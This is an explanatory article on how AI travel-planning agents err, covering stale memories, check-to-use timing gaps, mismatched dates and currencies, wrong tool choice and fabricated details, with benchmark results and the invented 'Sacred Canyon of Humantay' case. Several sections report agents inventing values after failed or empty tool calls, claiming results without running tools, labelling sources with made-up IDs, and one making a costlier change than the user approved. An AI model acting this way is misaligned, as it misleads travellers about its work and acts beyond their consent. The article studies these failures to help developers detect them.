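*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the agent should stop planning a commute by bicycle. If one of the Boston travellers had the same accident, the agent should drop the walk near Sintra.

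The benchmark contains three questions for each case. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another is an ordinary request, such as help with planning this week's commute. The third assumes the old fact is still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. In half of the cases, the later message is about the same fact as the earlier one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the agent has to infer how one fact affects another, as with the broken leg.

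The best of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, with large differences between the questions:

| Question | Change to the same fact | Change to a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| Request that takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |

The last row matters most for travel, because travellers often build assumptions into their requests. A traveller who says "Book the $640 flight" assumes that it still costs $640. STALE doesn't test fares, but an agent that accepts a false premise about a broken leg may well accept one about a price.

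An agent can find the newer message and still make the error. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved it for 77.5% of the requests with a false premise and still got 99% of those wrong. Chao and colleagues had more success with a program that compares each new message with the stored memories and marks outdated ones before anyone asks about them. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still got fewer than half of the ordinary requests right. For a demanding walk or an expensive booking, the agent should ask whether the old preference still applies.

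### The gap between checking and acting

An agent can re-check the fare and still act on old data. Suppose it gets a price of $640 and prepares the booking, but the airline changes the fare before the booking request arrives. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a program relies on a check even though what it checked has since changed.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study this problem in agents. It contains 66 tasks in banking, messaging, office work and travel, each of which requires at least two tool calls. By examining the calls by hand, the researchers found that 56 tasks had a possible gap of this kind. They then tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

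- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent sees it, for example by adding an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State monitoring uses a list of risky pairs of tool calls. When the agent is about to complete such a pair, the software stops it and alerts the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
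- Tool fusing combines the check and the action in a single tool, so the model doesn't have to read the first result before requesting the next step. In the messaging tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which is too small to support a firm estimate of the benefit. The evidence for a shorter gap is clearer.

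For ordinary fares, though, those 1.7 seconds matter much less than the two-hour lunch. If a fare changes once a day on average, the probability that it changes is about 0.002% within 1.7 seconds and 8% within two hours. Seconds matter more when many people are trying to book the last room. The gap between checking and booking also grows if the agent finds a higher price and waits ten minutes for the couple to approve it.

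Tool fusing is still useful in travel, but for a different reason. It takes the decision to re-check away from the model. A developer can build re-pricing into the booking tool, so that when the couple write "book it" after lunch, the agent can't book without a fresh check. The offer can still change between that check and the sale, and only the supplier can prevent that.

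## Correct data put together wrongly

Rechecking every price just before booking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong dates. The Boston couple's hotel may confirm that the room still costs $150 a night from 10 March, but the couple don't land in Lisbon until 11 March.

A mismatch occurs when the data are correct and current but don't fit each other or the request. A developer can often tell a mismatch from stale data by repeating the tool call with the same parameters. A call that reaches the supplier replaces stale data, but it doesn't fix a mismatch because it returns the same correct data.

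An agent can create a mismatch when it requests data, reads a result, or combines several results into a plan.

### Asking for the wrong thing

The agent has to work out the hotel dates from the couple's departure date. If it searches for a room from 10 to 15 March, the stay costs $750 instead of $600 and the trip comes to $2,030. The trip then wrongly appears to be over budget, and the agent may move the couple to a cheaper hotel. If it searches from 10 to 14 March, the error is harder to notice because the total is still correct.

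Dates are a common source of error. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B) on 2,500 requests in Chinese that needed a tool, and compared their calls with verified correct ones. The models entered wrong parameters in 17% to 21% of the requests. Date and time errors accounted for 8 to 10 percentage points of that, more than missing parameters or other wrong values. With a larger share of easy requests, the overall rate fell to between 8% and 12%, but date and time errors were still the largest group. Because the rates vary with the mix of requests, they don't predict how often a travel-planning agent will get a date wrong.

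A benchmark made only of trips gives much lower error rates. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, tested agents on 281 trips to US national parks, using a database of hotel and flight offers collected from Booking.com. They counted three classes of tool-call error:

- A tool-name error is a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- A parameter error is a parameter name or type that the tool doesn't accept.
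- A content error is a wrong value that makes the call fail.

In results updated in 2026, these errors affected 0.3% of calls by Claude Opus 4.6, about 1.5% by GPT-5 and 12% by the small model Qwen3-8B. The two benchmarks' results are compatible because they count errors differently. COMPASS counts a call as correct if it runs, so a hotel search from the wrong date counts as correct. It also counts single calls, while PluginEval counts whole requests. Qin and colleagues point out that a low error rate is necessary for a good plan but doesn't guarantee one.

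Agents make similar mistakes with airports and currencies. In an example from *SEAL* (2026), a user asks for a flight between two fictional cities, Rivermist and Stonebrook. The model guesses the airport codes, although it could have looked them up. When the tool finds no route between those airports, the model tells the user that there is no direct flight between the cities. Later the user gives a budget of 15,400 pounds, and the model enters the number without converting it to the currency the tool expects. Agents can recover from this kind of error. In an example from *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent had to enter a budget of 20,000 yuan in a tool that takes US dollars, and it corrected its own entry to $2,857.14 before continuing.

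### Choosing the wrong tool

An agent can also call the wrong tool and get correct data that doesn't answer the question it was asked. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates these selection errors from argument errors, such as passing the tool a wrong date.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests tool selection with more than 1,200 tools from travel and nine other fields. It describes two patterns of error that matter for trips. One is confusing similar tools. When asked for a list of hotel amenity codes, a model called Airbnb's amenities tool instead of Priceline's. The other is choosing a tool that can't take the needed parameter. When asked for airports in France, a model chose a tool that returns a worldwide list and has no country setting. The list may be accurate, but the agent then has to pick out the French airports itself.

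He and colleagues give no separate rate for either pattern. Their overall scores show how often each model chose exactly the expected set of tools, first for direct requests and then for indirect ones that expressed the same needs less explicitly:

| Model | Direct requests | Indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 44.0% |
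| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 21.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65.2% | 17.4% |

An indirect request might ask for "somewhere that past guests have loved" instead of asking directly for hotels sorted by review score. Claude 4's parameter score fell much less, from 83.9% to 79.4%, so the main difficulty was working out which tools to use.

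The scores for indirect requests are probably too low. One such request is for guest reviews from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", and the expected tool is Priceline's. An agent that chose Hotels.com would fail, although many travellers would accept its answer.

All ten models date from 2025. In the newer PluginEval, models still failed to call a required tool in 14% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 34% (GPT-5.4) of the requests that needed one. The tasks differ, so comparing the results doesn't show whether tool selection has improved.

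### Misreading the answer

Even a perfect call returns numbers that the agent has to interpret. To find the right answers for its tasks, COMPASS calculates the price of a stay as

cost = rooms × price per night × nights,

where the number of rooms is the number of guests divided by the room's capacity, rounded up. For the couple, that is 1 × $150 × 4 = $600. If the agent reads $150 as the price of the whole stay, it hides $450 and reports a total of $1,430.

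The couple could still afford that trip. The greater danger is that the agent might spend the $570 it calculates is left. It might upgrade them to a room at $500, which would bring the total to $1,780 by its calculation but $3,280 in reality.

Errors that overstate the cost of a trip are harder to notice. Suppose the flight tool returns $1,280 for both travellers and the agent takes this as the price per person. It calculates $2,560 for the flights and rejects them as too expensive, so the couple never see a trip they could have afforded. Taxes can cause a smaller error. If the room price leaves out a local tax of, say, $5 per person per night, the couple owe another $40 for a four-night stay.

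*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a misread room price in the log of a real test run. The task came from TravelPlanner, a travel-planning benchmark that gives accommodation prices per night, but the part of the agent that handled accommodation recorded several of them as totals for two nights. The error remained after planning and verification. A later step corrected the budget for food and activities but left the accommodation total unchanged.

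The origin of such an error is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, 685 of them from TravelPlanner, and had people mark the step where each went wrong. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after that point. Two people marking the same run chose exactly the same step only 40% of the time. The best automatic method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the marked step in 19% of the TravelPlanner runs.

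Sometimes the agent interprets the unit correctly and still gets the sum wrong. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), the model Command A quoted £780 for a hotel stay, then listed £240 for a single room and £600 for two doubles, which add up to £840.

An agent can also confuse time zones, because a tool may return either local time or universal time (UTC). Suppose the couple are away when the United States puts its clocks forward on 14 March 2027. Portugal won't change its clocks until 28 March, so Lisbon will be five hours ahead of Boston when they leave and four hours ahead when they fly home on 15 March. If the flight tool gives their arrival home as 19:00 UTC, they will land at 15:00 Boston time, but an agent that still subtracts five hours will order the taxi for 14:00.

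Small models often get time and date calculations wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested several on 500 realistic questions about clock changes, time zones, the date line and calendar rules. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) reviewed 200 wrong answers from the older Llama 3 70B and traced almost half to a wrong UTC offset for at least one place, and a quarter to daylight saving time. These results don't show how the strongest current models would do. But an agent has little reason to do the conversion itself, because it can call an ordinary software library of time-zone rules, like the one the 2026 benchmark relies on for its synthetic questions.

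### Joining answers that don't fit

An agent may make every call and read every answer correctly but still combine answers that don't belong together. In a COMPASS case study, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August. It searched only two dates, without giving a reason, and then set hotel dates that didn't match the flights. An agent in *PIVOT* (2026) chose a return flight that landed at 21:40, although the traveller had asked to arrive between 14:00 and 18:00. The correct arrival time was in the search result. A correction step found a suitable flight and rebuilt the itinerary with three more tool calls.

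An agent that matches records by name can combine data about two different places. Suppose Lisbon has a Casa do Sol and a Casa do Sol Suites. The agent finds a price for one, looks up the details by name, and gets the other hotel's breakfast and cancellation terms. COMPASS's hotel-details tool accepts partial names, which makes this error possible, but it also accepts the hotel's ID number. An agent that passes the ID number from one call to the next avoids the error.

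A similar error can occur in cities with several airports. If the couple fly to Lisbon through Paris on separate tickets, the agent might pair a flight into Charles de Gaulle with one out of Orly. Two hours between the flights may look like enough because both airports serve Paris, but the couple would have to collect their bags and cross the city.

The more parts a plan has, the more chances there are for two of them to clash. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 650 group trips and ran nine automatic checks on each plan, covering transport, accommodation, schedules and missing costs. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, passed all nine checks on 12% of its plans, and GPT-5.1 did so on only 1%. Not every failure was a clash between parts of the plan.

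### When the traveller wants the cheapest trip

A plan can be consistent and within budget and still not match the request, as when the couple ask for the cheapest trip and the agent returns the first affordable one.

COMPASS measures this by calculating every possible plan in its database. The leading closed models met all the stated requirements in 70% to 90% of tasks, but their plans were among the best few percent of valid options in only roughly 20% to 60% of tasks.

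Qin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how agents gather information. They counted the different successful calls an agent made (search effort) and the different offers those calls returned (search yield). Stronger models tended to have more of both, though this is a correlation, and stronger models may also reason better about what they find. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different calls, and its results got worse when it did. When the researchers let it write programs to search and compare offers, it handled large searches well, and the share of its plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%.

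Asking the agent to check its work, without giving it new information, made no clear difference. GPT-5 reached the top 5% in 52.4% of conversations with simulated users who questioned its suggestions and in 55.6% of those with users who trusted them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Which errors a program can detect

Checking the format of a tool call catches few of these errors. *Gecko* (2026) separates syntactic errors, which break the tool's rules, from semantic errors, which follow the rules but contain an unsuitable value. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), wrong values made up 10.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, compared with 1.1% for wrong data types.

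A program can find many semantic errors by comparing items of data with each other. Others become visible only when it compares the plan with the traveller's request, and some only the traveller can spot:

| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The listed room prices don't add up to the total | The plan's own figures |
| One flight lands at Charles de Gaulle and the next leaves from Orly | The airport codes |
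| The hotel stay starts the day before the flight lands | The flight and hotel dates |
| The agent treats a nightly price as the price of the stay | The tool's output or documentation, if either states the unit |
| The agent searches for one adult instead of two | The traveller's request |
| The agent enters pounds as dollars | The request, if it names the currency |
| The whole trip goes to the wrong Naples | The traveller |

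*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a case in which an airline passenger agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent then made a change that cost $209. A program could have compared the two amounts and stopped the change because they differed. Programs can also check whether a day's journeys fit into the time available.

A discrepancy that the program detects may not be an error. Overnight flights from Boston reach Lisbon in the morning, and some travellers pay for the previous night so that they can go straight to bed. The program should therefore point out the 10 March check-in and let the couple decide whether to change it.

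An agent can confuse Naples, Italy, with Naples, Florida. If the flight goes to Italy and the hotel is in Florida, a program can catch the mismatch. But if the agent assumes Florida from the start when the traveler meant Italy, the flights, hotel and weather forecast will all match, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The agent therefore needs to confirm the state or country before it searches.

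### A fare meant for another buyer

Some wrong fares could be explained by either a mismatch or stale data. Airlines can charge different fares depending on the country where the customer buys the ticket (the point of sale) and the passenger type, such as adult, child or student. Suppose the flight tool returns $640, the current fare for tickets sold in Portugal, while customers in the United States pay $710. The couple see $710 at checkout and conclude that the price has gone up.

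The $640 fare is a mismatch rather than a stale price, because it was never available to this couple. Re-pricing alone won't help, so the agent has to correct the point of sale and search again.

A cache can cause a mismatch even when the agent correctly asks for a US fare. Suppose the cache files fares only by route and date, and returns one it stored for a Portuguese customer. A new call that bypasses the cache now returns $710, which makes the mismatch look like a fare increase. Shortening the cache's time limit would make the error rarer but wouldn't remove it, since even a one-minute-old Portuguese fare is wrong for a customer in Boston. The cache has to store the point of sale and passenger type with each fare, and return the fare only when both match the request.

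## Details that no tool returned

An agent can put a price, an address or a footpath in the plan when it has no data for it. This differs from a mismatch, which starts from data that a service returned.

A detail is fabricated when no tool output or other source, such as the traveller's own messages, supports it. Details that the agent correctly works out from its sources, such as the $1,880 total for the Boston couple's trip, count as supported. A fabricated detail can turn out to be true, and the word "fabricated" doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

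A fabricated detail may look the same to a traveller as one that is stale or comes from a false source. A stale fare had support when the service recorded it, and a new tool call can replace it. If a web page lists a 9 km walk near Sintra as 5 km, an agent that copies the figure has not fabricated it, even if someone invented the whole page, and a better page can correct it. If the agent fabricated the detail, it has to find a source for it or leave it out.

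| Statement in the couple's plan | What the agent had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The flight costs $640 (it now costs $710) | A search result from noon | Stale |
| The walk is 5 km long (it is 9 km) | A web page that says 5 km | False source |
| The hotel's correct street address | Only what the model learned in training | Fabricated, though true |
| The hotel is quiet | A listing with a price and a star rating | Fabricated |
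| The hotel is quiet | A listing that says the rooms face a courtyard | Goes beyond the evidence |

### A correct address and a "quiet" hotel

The definition counts a correct address as fabricated if no tool returned it, because a model can produce a wrong address in the same way and nothing in the plan would distinguish the two. One call to a hotel-details tool would give the address a source. Taken literally, the definition also covers the statement that Lisbon is in Portugal, so a developer can reasonably apply it only to details that the traveller will act on.

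Studies don't always count recalled facts as fabrication. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a tool returned a different value from the one a model would probably remember. The tasks covered fields such as finance and medicine, not travel. Models added invented information to the tool's answer in only 0.1% to 2.4% of tasks, but they made no valid tool call in 12% to 29% and called the tool without using its answer in 0.7% to 30%. An answer from memory would normally be counted in one of these last two groups, so the low fabrication rate doesn't show that models rarely rely on memory.

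The word "quiet" is harder to judge because the agent may have inferred it. A room on a courtyard is often quieter than one on the street, so the listing supports a weaker statement than the plan makes, and a light sleeper might choose the hotel for that word alone. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) lists inferences presented as verified facts among the errors of AI agents, along with invented tool runs and wrong counts. Descriptions are also harder to check automatically than prices. A program can search the tool outputs for "$150", but the agent may have based "quiet" on a sentence that doesn't contain the word.

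### How invented details enter a plan

Sometimes an agent presents details that no tool returned because the tool never ran. For example, the model may write a request for a Lisbon hotel search and, in the same output, an answer that includes a hotel at $150 a night. If the program running the model checks for a final answer first, it will show the user that hotel and never send the search request.

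*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported a result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Across the nine proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 runs, and in 462 of these the model had written a call and a final answer together. The tested models are old, but the fault was largely caused by the software. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its built-in tool-calling format. A provenance record must therefore list the calls that ran, not the calls that the model wrote.

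When a tool does run, it can fail or return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with questions from 16 fields, including flights and weather. Each question needed an exact value, and the tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without support or a false reason for not answering. Almost all the dishonest responses were of the first kind. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate depended on what came back:

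| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "Success", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "Success", with unreadable text as the value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated information or no available value | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the field that the question needed | 14.0% |
| "Success", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "Success", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error message (server error or timeout) | 0% |

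The higher figures include responses that passed on the unusable text as the answer, an error that is less convincing than an invented fare. The last row matters most for the couple's trip. If the flight search times out and the program reports the timeout, the model will probably tell the couple, but it is more likely to make up the $640 fare if the program reports a successful search with no fares.

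But an error message doesn't always prevent fabrication. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents longer tasks with files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail. In one experiment, they changed only what the faulty tool returned. Agents gave a fabricated answer in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. The message lowered the rate from 25% to 0% with DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% with the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

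The two studies seem to disagree about incomplete results. Sethi and colleagues found them the safest of the "successful" failures, while Kaynar and colleagues found them the most dangerous. This is probably because the first study cut the tool's answer off before the value, so the gap was visible, whereas the second gave the agent a result that looked complete. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported $32,000 as the total, when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but by the definition above it goes beyond the evidence, because the rows do support a smaller claim. A travel-planning agent would make the same error if it received only the first page of hotel results and called a $150 room the cheapest in Lisbon.

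Compulsory fields in a form also encourage agents to invent details. If the couple's plan must have a line for checked bags and the flight search returned nothing about them, the agent may write "one free bag each" rather than leave the line blank. In the table above, a missing field led to a dishonest response about one time in seven. Models may fill a field with something convenient even when they have the right data. *VeriTrip* (2026), a travel benchmark that asks for evidence, shows a plan in which GPT-4o-mini labelled its source documents 1, 2 and 3, although the search tool had returned their real ID numbers. Developers can prevent some of these errors by accepting "not stated" in every field.

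In a long planning session, the agent may retrieve the right data but fail to use it. For example, it might look up walks near Sintra, compare dozens of flights and hotels, and then write a plan that names a trail from memory instead of the one it found. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports that agents occasionally included places missing from its database, and that their inputs often exceeded 20,000 tokens. It lists these as separate problems and doesn't show that long inputs caused agents to include those places.

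Finally, the request may be impossible. If the couple insist on a rooftop pool for $150 a night and the search finds no such hotel, the agent should tell them and ask which requirement to drop. It might instead keep the $150 room and add a pool to the description. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chose a city, found no private room there that allowed parties, and carried on with the plan when it should have tried another city. Models in *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark of travel conversations, also made mistakes when deciding whether to plan, ask a question or report that a request was impossible. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 267 impossible trips among its 800 and gives credit for correctly refusing them.

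Telling a model not to invent anything has a limited effect. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, this instruction lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but made no improvement when the tool returned partial data. A model can't report missing data that it hasn't detected. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, to show whether the tool had returned a usable value. However, each of their questions required only one value, and a trip contains dozens. A travel plan would need a status for each fact, because a single "OK" could cover both a real fare and an invented baggage allowance.

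### Invented details in whole itineraries

In *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often complete plans contain such errors by comparing generated plans with itineraries based on real ones. They collected detailed, highly rated itineraries from online travel agencies, written for independent travellers and covering 40 Chinese cities. They then added flights or trains, and nearby restaurants where the original listed no meals. A language model rewrote these as timed plans, and another step generated a matching request for each. The final set has nearly 4,000 itineraries, 703 of them for testing, and a database of more than 500,000 sights, hotels and restaurants.

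The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models. Each model wrote a plan directly from the request. With GPT-4o mini, they also tried step-by-step reasoning, ReAct, and Reflexion, a method in which the model reviews its earlier attempts. In all tests, the models received lists of suitable transport, sights, restaurants and hotels, so they didn't have to search.

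A language model then extracted the places and activities from each plan, and a program looked for them in the database. A plan failed if any were missing. The failure rate was 3.4% for GPT-4o, 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 22.0% for o1-mini.

Some of these failures are mismatches rather than fabrications. Shen and colleagues found that o1-mini occasionally made up travel details but more often confused real ones, for example by misapplying a transport arrangement or listing a restaurant as a sight. They didn't count the two kinds of error separately, so the 22.0% is not o1-mini's fabrication rate. The check may also miss some inventions, such as restaurants' opening hours and must-try dishes. The direct-planning prompt asks for these details, which the restaurant data don't contain, but also forbids the model to invent information.

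Plans for longer trips tended to have more errors. On a combined check for unsupported and missing information, o1-mini passed 83.9% of the time for trips of two or three days and 71.9% for trips of four to seven days. This may only be because longer plans have more details to get wrong. If each day carried the same risk, the extra days alone would lower the pass rate to about 74%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the longer trips.

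GPT-4o mini passed the combined check on 79.4% of its plans when it wrote them directly. Splitting planning into steps raised that to 97.3%. In that version, the model ranked the sights and drafted a schedule with each sight's ID number, and a later step added restaurants near those sights and a central hotel.

Checking that every place in a plan exists won't reveal whether the stops are too far apart, just as it won't reveal the wrong hotel dates. In direct plans by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, consecutive stops, including hotels and restaurants, were on average more than 17 km apart in a straight line, compared with 7.3 km in the real itineraries. Between sights alone, the average was 16 to 17 km in the models' plans and 5.8 km in the real itineraries.

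The models tested in TripTailor are all old now. Qi and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, and required every place and service in a plan to exist in their database.

### The "Sacred Canyon of Humantay"

In September 2025, the BBC reported the best-known case of an invented destination. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a guide in Peru, met two tourists who planned to hike without a guide to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot with a confident, vivid description. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* quotes him as saying that no such canyon exists and that its name combines two places unrelated to the description. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636*, one tourist had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near the town of Mollepata. Gongora Meza warned that people who follow such advice could end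 up at 4,000 metres without enough oxygen or a phone signal.

The case shows how an invented place can put people in danger, but not how the place was invented. Nobody has established which program the tourists used. Futurism quotes the guide as mentioning ChatGPT, but the name is in square brackets, which means an editor added it. It is also unclear what the tourists asked and whether the program searched the web. If it didn't search, the model may have made up the canyon from names it had learned in training. If it did, it may have found nothing and invented the canyon, combined results about two real places, or copied a page that already described the canyon. In the last case, the program would have repeated a false source rather than fabricated anything.

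Later accounts add little evidence because many outlets picked up the BBC's story, as fialka notes in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*. Some also claim more than the guide did. *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says that tourists were stranded and calls the case direct harm to people, but the guide's quoted words describe a danger, not an injury. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

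Surveys can't show how common such cases are either. KRDO's *Survey* (2026) reports a study by Greetwell, a travel concierge company, in which one in six travellers who used AI said it had recommended a place, tour or activity that wasn't real. Greetwell has a commercial interest in the result, because travellers who distrust AI may turn to a concierge. The respondents also had to judge for themselves what was real, and they could easily mistake a restaurant that had closed, which is a case of stale data, for one that never existed.

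The figure is also a share of travellers, not of recommendations. If each traveller received 50 recommendations, an error rate of about 0.4% would be enough for one in six to get at least one invented place. With ten recommendations each, the rate would have to be about 1.8%. Resultsense's *AI Travel Planning Tools Create Dangerous ‘Hallucinations’ for Travellers* (2025) cites an earlier survey which found that 33% had received false information, but that includes any wrong fact, such as old opening hours. Neither figure distinguishes agents that search live data from chatbots that answer from memory.

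## Recommendations that cannot be checked

If the Boston couple's agent recommends a walk near Sintra, the couple can't tell from the wording whether the agent read about the walk or made it up. A source lets them find out. A recommendation is verifiable if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Does the plan give a source?
2. Does the source exist, so that the traveller can open it?
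3. Does the source contain what the plan claims?
4. Is the source current and trustworthy?

Each question depends on the one before it, since nobody can look for a claim on a page that doesn't open. The questions also become harder to answer. A program can detect a missing link or one that leads to an error page. A person or another language model has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim, and even then may not be able to tell whether the claim is true.

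| What the couple's plan offers | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "A lovely 5 km loop", with no link | No source |
| The same words, with a link to an error page | The source doesn't exist |
| A link to a page about a palace that never mentions the loop | The source doesn't contain the claim |
| A link to an old description of a path that has since closed | The source isn't current |
| A link to a page by someone who has never been there | The source isn't trustworthy |

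An unverifiable recommendation isn't always fabricated, because fabrication depends on what information the agent had when it wrote the plan, not on what the traveller can check. If an agent read a good page about a walk but left out the link, the advice is sound but the traveller can't verify it. A fabricated recommendation can also be verifiable, if the agent describes a walk from memory, then searches for a page to attach and happens to find one that supports the description.

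### Facts and judgements

Travellers can usually check a museum's opening hours on the museum's own page, but "best for families" is a judgement. A link to a hotel website that uses the phrase proves only that the hotel advertises itself that way.

An agent can still give evidence for a judgement. It can list facts that matter to families, such as cots, rooms for four or a shallow pool, report how guests with children rated the hotel, or name the guidebook that recommends it. The word "best" also implies a comparison, so the agent should state which hotels it compared. It might write, "Of the 12 hotels under $160 that the search returned, families rated this one highest, at 8.9 from 310 reviews." A family can check every part of that sentence and still decide that the hotel wouldn't suit their teenager.

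The number of reviews matters because a few guests can produce a very high average by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is 2/√n for n reviews, or about 0.9 points for five reviews and 0.07 for 800. A hotel with an average of 9.8 from five reviews may be no better than one with 9.0 from 800. The formula assumes that the reviews are honest and independent.

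### How often plans agree with their sources

*VeriTrip*, the benchmark in which GPT-4o-mini replaced document IDs with 1, 2 and 3, tests whether agents can plan trips from ordinary web documents. Its 8,210 documents and 4,146 images cover flights, trains, hotels and sights for 15 popular cities in China and the United States. Hotel pages came from the Chinese travel agency Ctrip, train times from China's railway booking site, and travel guides from users of the social network RedNote. Most of the dated material is from September to November 2025.

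A language model removed advertisements and personal information but kept outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors so that the collection would resemble the real web. The researchers then froze the collection and extracted an answer key that the agents couldn't see. The key has nearly 58,000 entries for transport, about 3,600 for accommodation and about 1,000 for sights. People compared every entry with the original document.

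Each of the 228 requests combines written requirements with a cropped photo of a place the traveller wants to visit. The agent can search the documents by keyword, search the images, and open a document by its ID. It then fills in tables for transport, accommodation and daily activities, and must cite evidence for each sight.

The benchmark produces five kinds of score:

- Delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent returns a plan in the required format. Other plans receive no further grading.
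- Factual reliability is the share of details, such as train numbers, departure times and hotel names, that match the answer key. Numbers and times must match exactly, while names may differ slightly. Restaurants don't count.
- Preference fulfilment measures how often plans meet wishes about things like food and room type.
- Pass rate covers requirements such as the budget and a possible order of events.
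- Average margin is the extra distance per stop compared with the shortest route.

On complex requests, the 11 models delivered a usable plan only 49% to 77% of the time. The table shows factual reliability and preference fulfilment:

| Model | Correct details, simple requests | Correct details, complex requests | Preferences met, simple requests | Preferences met, complex requests | Tool calls per complex request |
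|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63% | 69% | 64% | 50% | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 66% | 58% | 45% | 8 |
| o3 | 47% | 53% | 55% | 28% | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 53% | 28% | 7% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 51% | 45% | 33% | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 49% | 53% | 34% | 12 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 49% | 51% | 22% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 48% | 46% | 36% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41% | 46% | 66% | 36% | 29 |
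| Qwen-VL-Max | 42% | 46% | 65% | 46% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 45% | 49% | 22% | 14 |

Even at the best model's rate, a plan with 20 such details would have about six wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current ones would do.

Every model got more details right on complex requests than on simple ones, but met fewer preferences. The researchers suggest that complex requests make agents search more, which improves the facts but leaves them less capacity to meet the traveller's preferences. The table only partly supports this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 66% with eight tool calls, while Qwen3-VL-235B made 29 calls and reached 46%. Complex requests also contain more preferences, so they would be harder to satisfy even if agents searched equally well.

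Wrong train and flight numbers and wrong times were common. When a first search failed, agents often filled in details from memory, despite instructions to search again. The other large group of errors concerned how long to spend at a sight, which *VeriTrip* checks against a recommended visit time. That recommendation is closer to a judgement than a fact. A plan that allows one hour for a museum instead of the recommended two isn't wrong, so the scores for factual reliability may be a little too low.

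GPT-4o-mini invented document IDs, so the traveller had nothing to open. The instructions may have contributed, because their example citation was also a plain number, 20. In another plan, Qwen-VL-Max found a high-speed train for the wrong date and used it without searching again, so the document was real but didn't support a journey on the planned date. A third agent received a photo of Wudaoying Hutong, an alley in Beijing, and recommended visiting "hutongs", the general word for such alleys. No source can confirm that advice because it doesn't name a place.

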